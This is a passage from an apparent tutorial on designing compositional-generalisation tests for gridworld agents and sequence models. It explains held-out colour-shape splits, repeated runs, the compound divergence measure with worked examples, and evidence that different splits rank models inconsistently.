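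Objects in a randomly generated gridworld have no usual place, so moving the target matters less there than on a robot's table, but it still takes almost no effort. The designer can swap the red square with the blue star, repeat the instruction, and count a pass only if the agent gets both versions right.

### Repeating the experiment

The last step is to repeat the training several times for each of the four sets of held-out goals, with different starting weights each time. Three runs per set make 12 runs. The designer should report results for every goal and every run, since an average of 50% could mean that all the runs are mediocre or that half of them fail completely.

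Experimenters should not use the held-out goals to choose the network's settings or decide when to stop training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) recommend making these choices on a random split, because otherwise information about the test leaks in through the settings.

### Compound divergence

A designer can easily see which combinations are new in a table of sixteen goals, but needs a way to measure novelty in a large dataset. Keysers and colleagues proposed one. They call components "atoms" and combinations "compounds", and look for splits in which training and test have nearly the same atoms but very different compounds.

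They compare two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅ (over atoms),
compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁ (over compounds).

In run 1 of the sixteen-goal split, the atoms are the four colours and four shapes, and the compounds are the colour-shape pairs. Each atom makes up 1/8 of the atoms in both sets, so the atom coefficient is 8 × √(1/8 × 1/8) = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. Each held-out pair has p = 0 and each training pair has q = 0, so every term in the compound coefficient is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. A random split with all sixteen pairs equally common in both sets would have a compound divergence of 0.

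The small exponent makes the measure sensitive to leaks. Suppose each of the four held-out goals makes up 1% of the training data. Each one then contributes 0.01^0.1 × 0.25^0.9, or about 0.18, and the compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.28. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.8. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often.

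They applied the measure to 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, which a network has to translate into database queries. A program built the splits by adding one example at a time to the training or test set, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making the compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7. Three types of network scored 97 to 99% on a random split and 15 to 19% on these splits. Across a range of splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length between training and test examples for 11 to 22%.

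Later papers apply the method to less tidy data. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) relaxes the condition on atoms, requiring only that each appear at least once in training. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* applies the measure to videos labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes.

In tests of agents, the measure counts only the compounds the designer lists, which will usually be phrases. It therefore misses a red square that was the target of "go to the square", or one that was in the background. A designer can avoid this by computing the measure separately for phrases, target objects and background objects.

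It also doesn't measure fairness. If the practised pairs are all equally common in training and the new pairs are all equally common in the test, Yang and colleagues' split of cubes and plates has an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1, the same ideal values as run 1. Yet the rule "match the colours" fits its training data perfectly. The scripts that follow rival rules would reveal this problem.

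### Different splits rank models differently

Evidence from text tasks suggests that one split, even a well-built one, may not stand in for the rest. Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on four datasets, with 18 splits in all, and checked whether the splits ranked the models in the same order. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

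The average agreement between two splits was 0.22. Six models make 15 pairs of models to compare, so two splits typically agreed about which model was better in roughly nine of them. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high agreement. When they retrained the models with different random seeds, a split's average agreement with itself was 0.76, so chance variation explains only part of the disagreement between splits.

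Splits that used the same method on different data gave rankings that hardly agreed, and the source of the data predicted the ranking better than the method did. Datasets written by people agreed with each other fairly well (0.54), while artificial ones agreed less (0.22).

The low figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. On SCAN's "jump" split, five of the six models scored below 1%, so their order is mostly noise. None of these tasks involves an agent acting in a world, but gridworlds show something similar. In Qiu and colleagues' relational task, cross-modal attention greatly improved a transformer's score on red squares but lowered it on targets in new positions.

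A designer therefore has to choose the row of the table that matches the question the test is meant to answer. A score on new colour-shape pairs is weak evidence of how an agent will handle new directions, and two agents with opposite weaknesses could have the same average across both kinds of goal.
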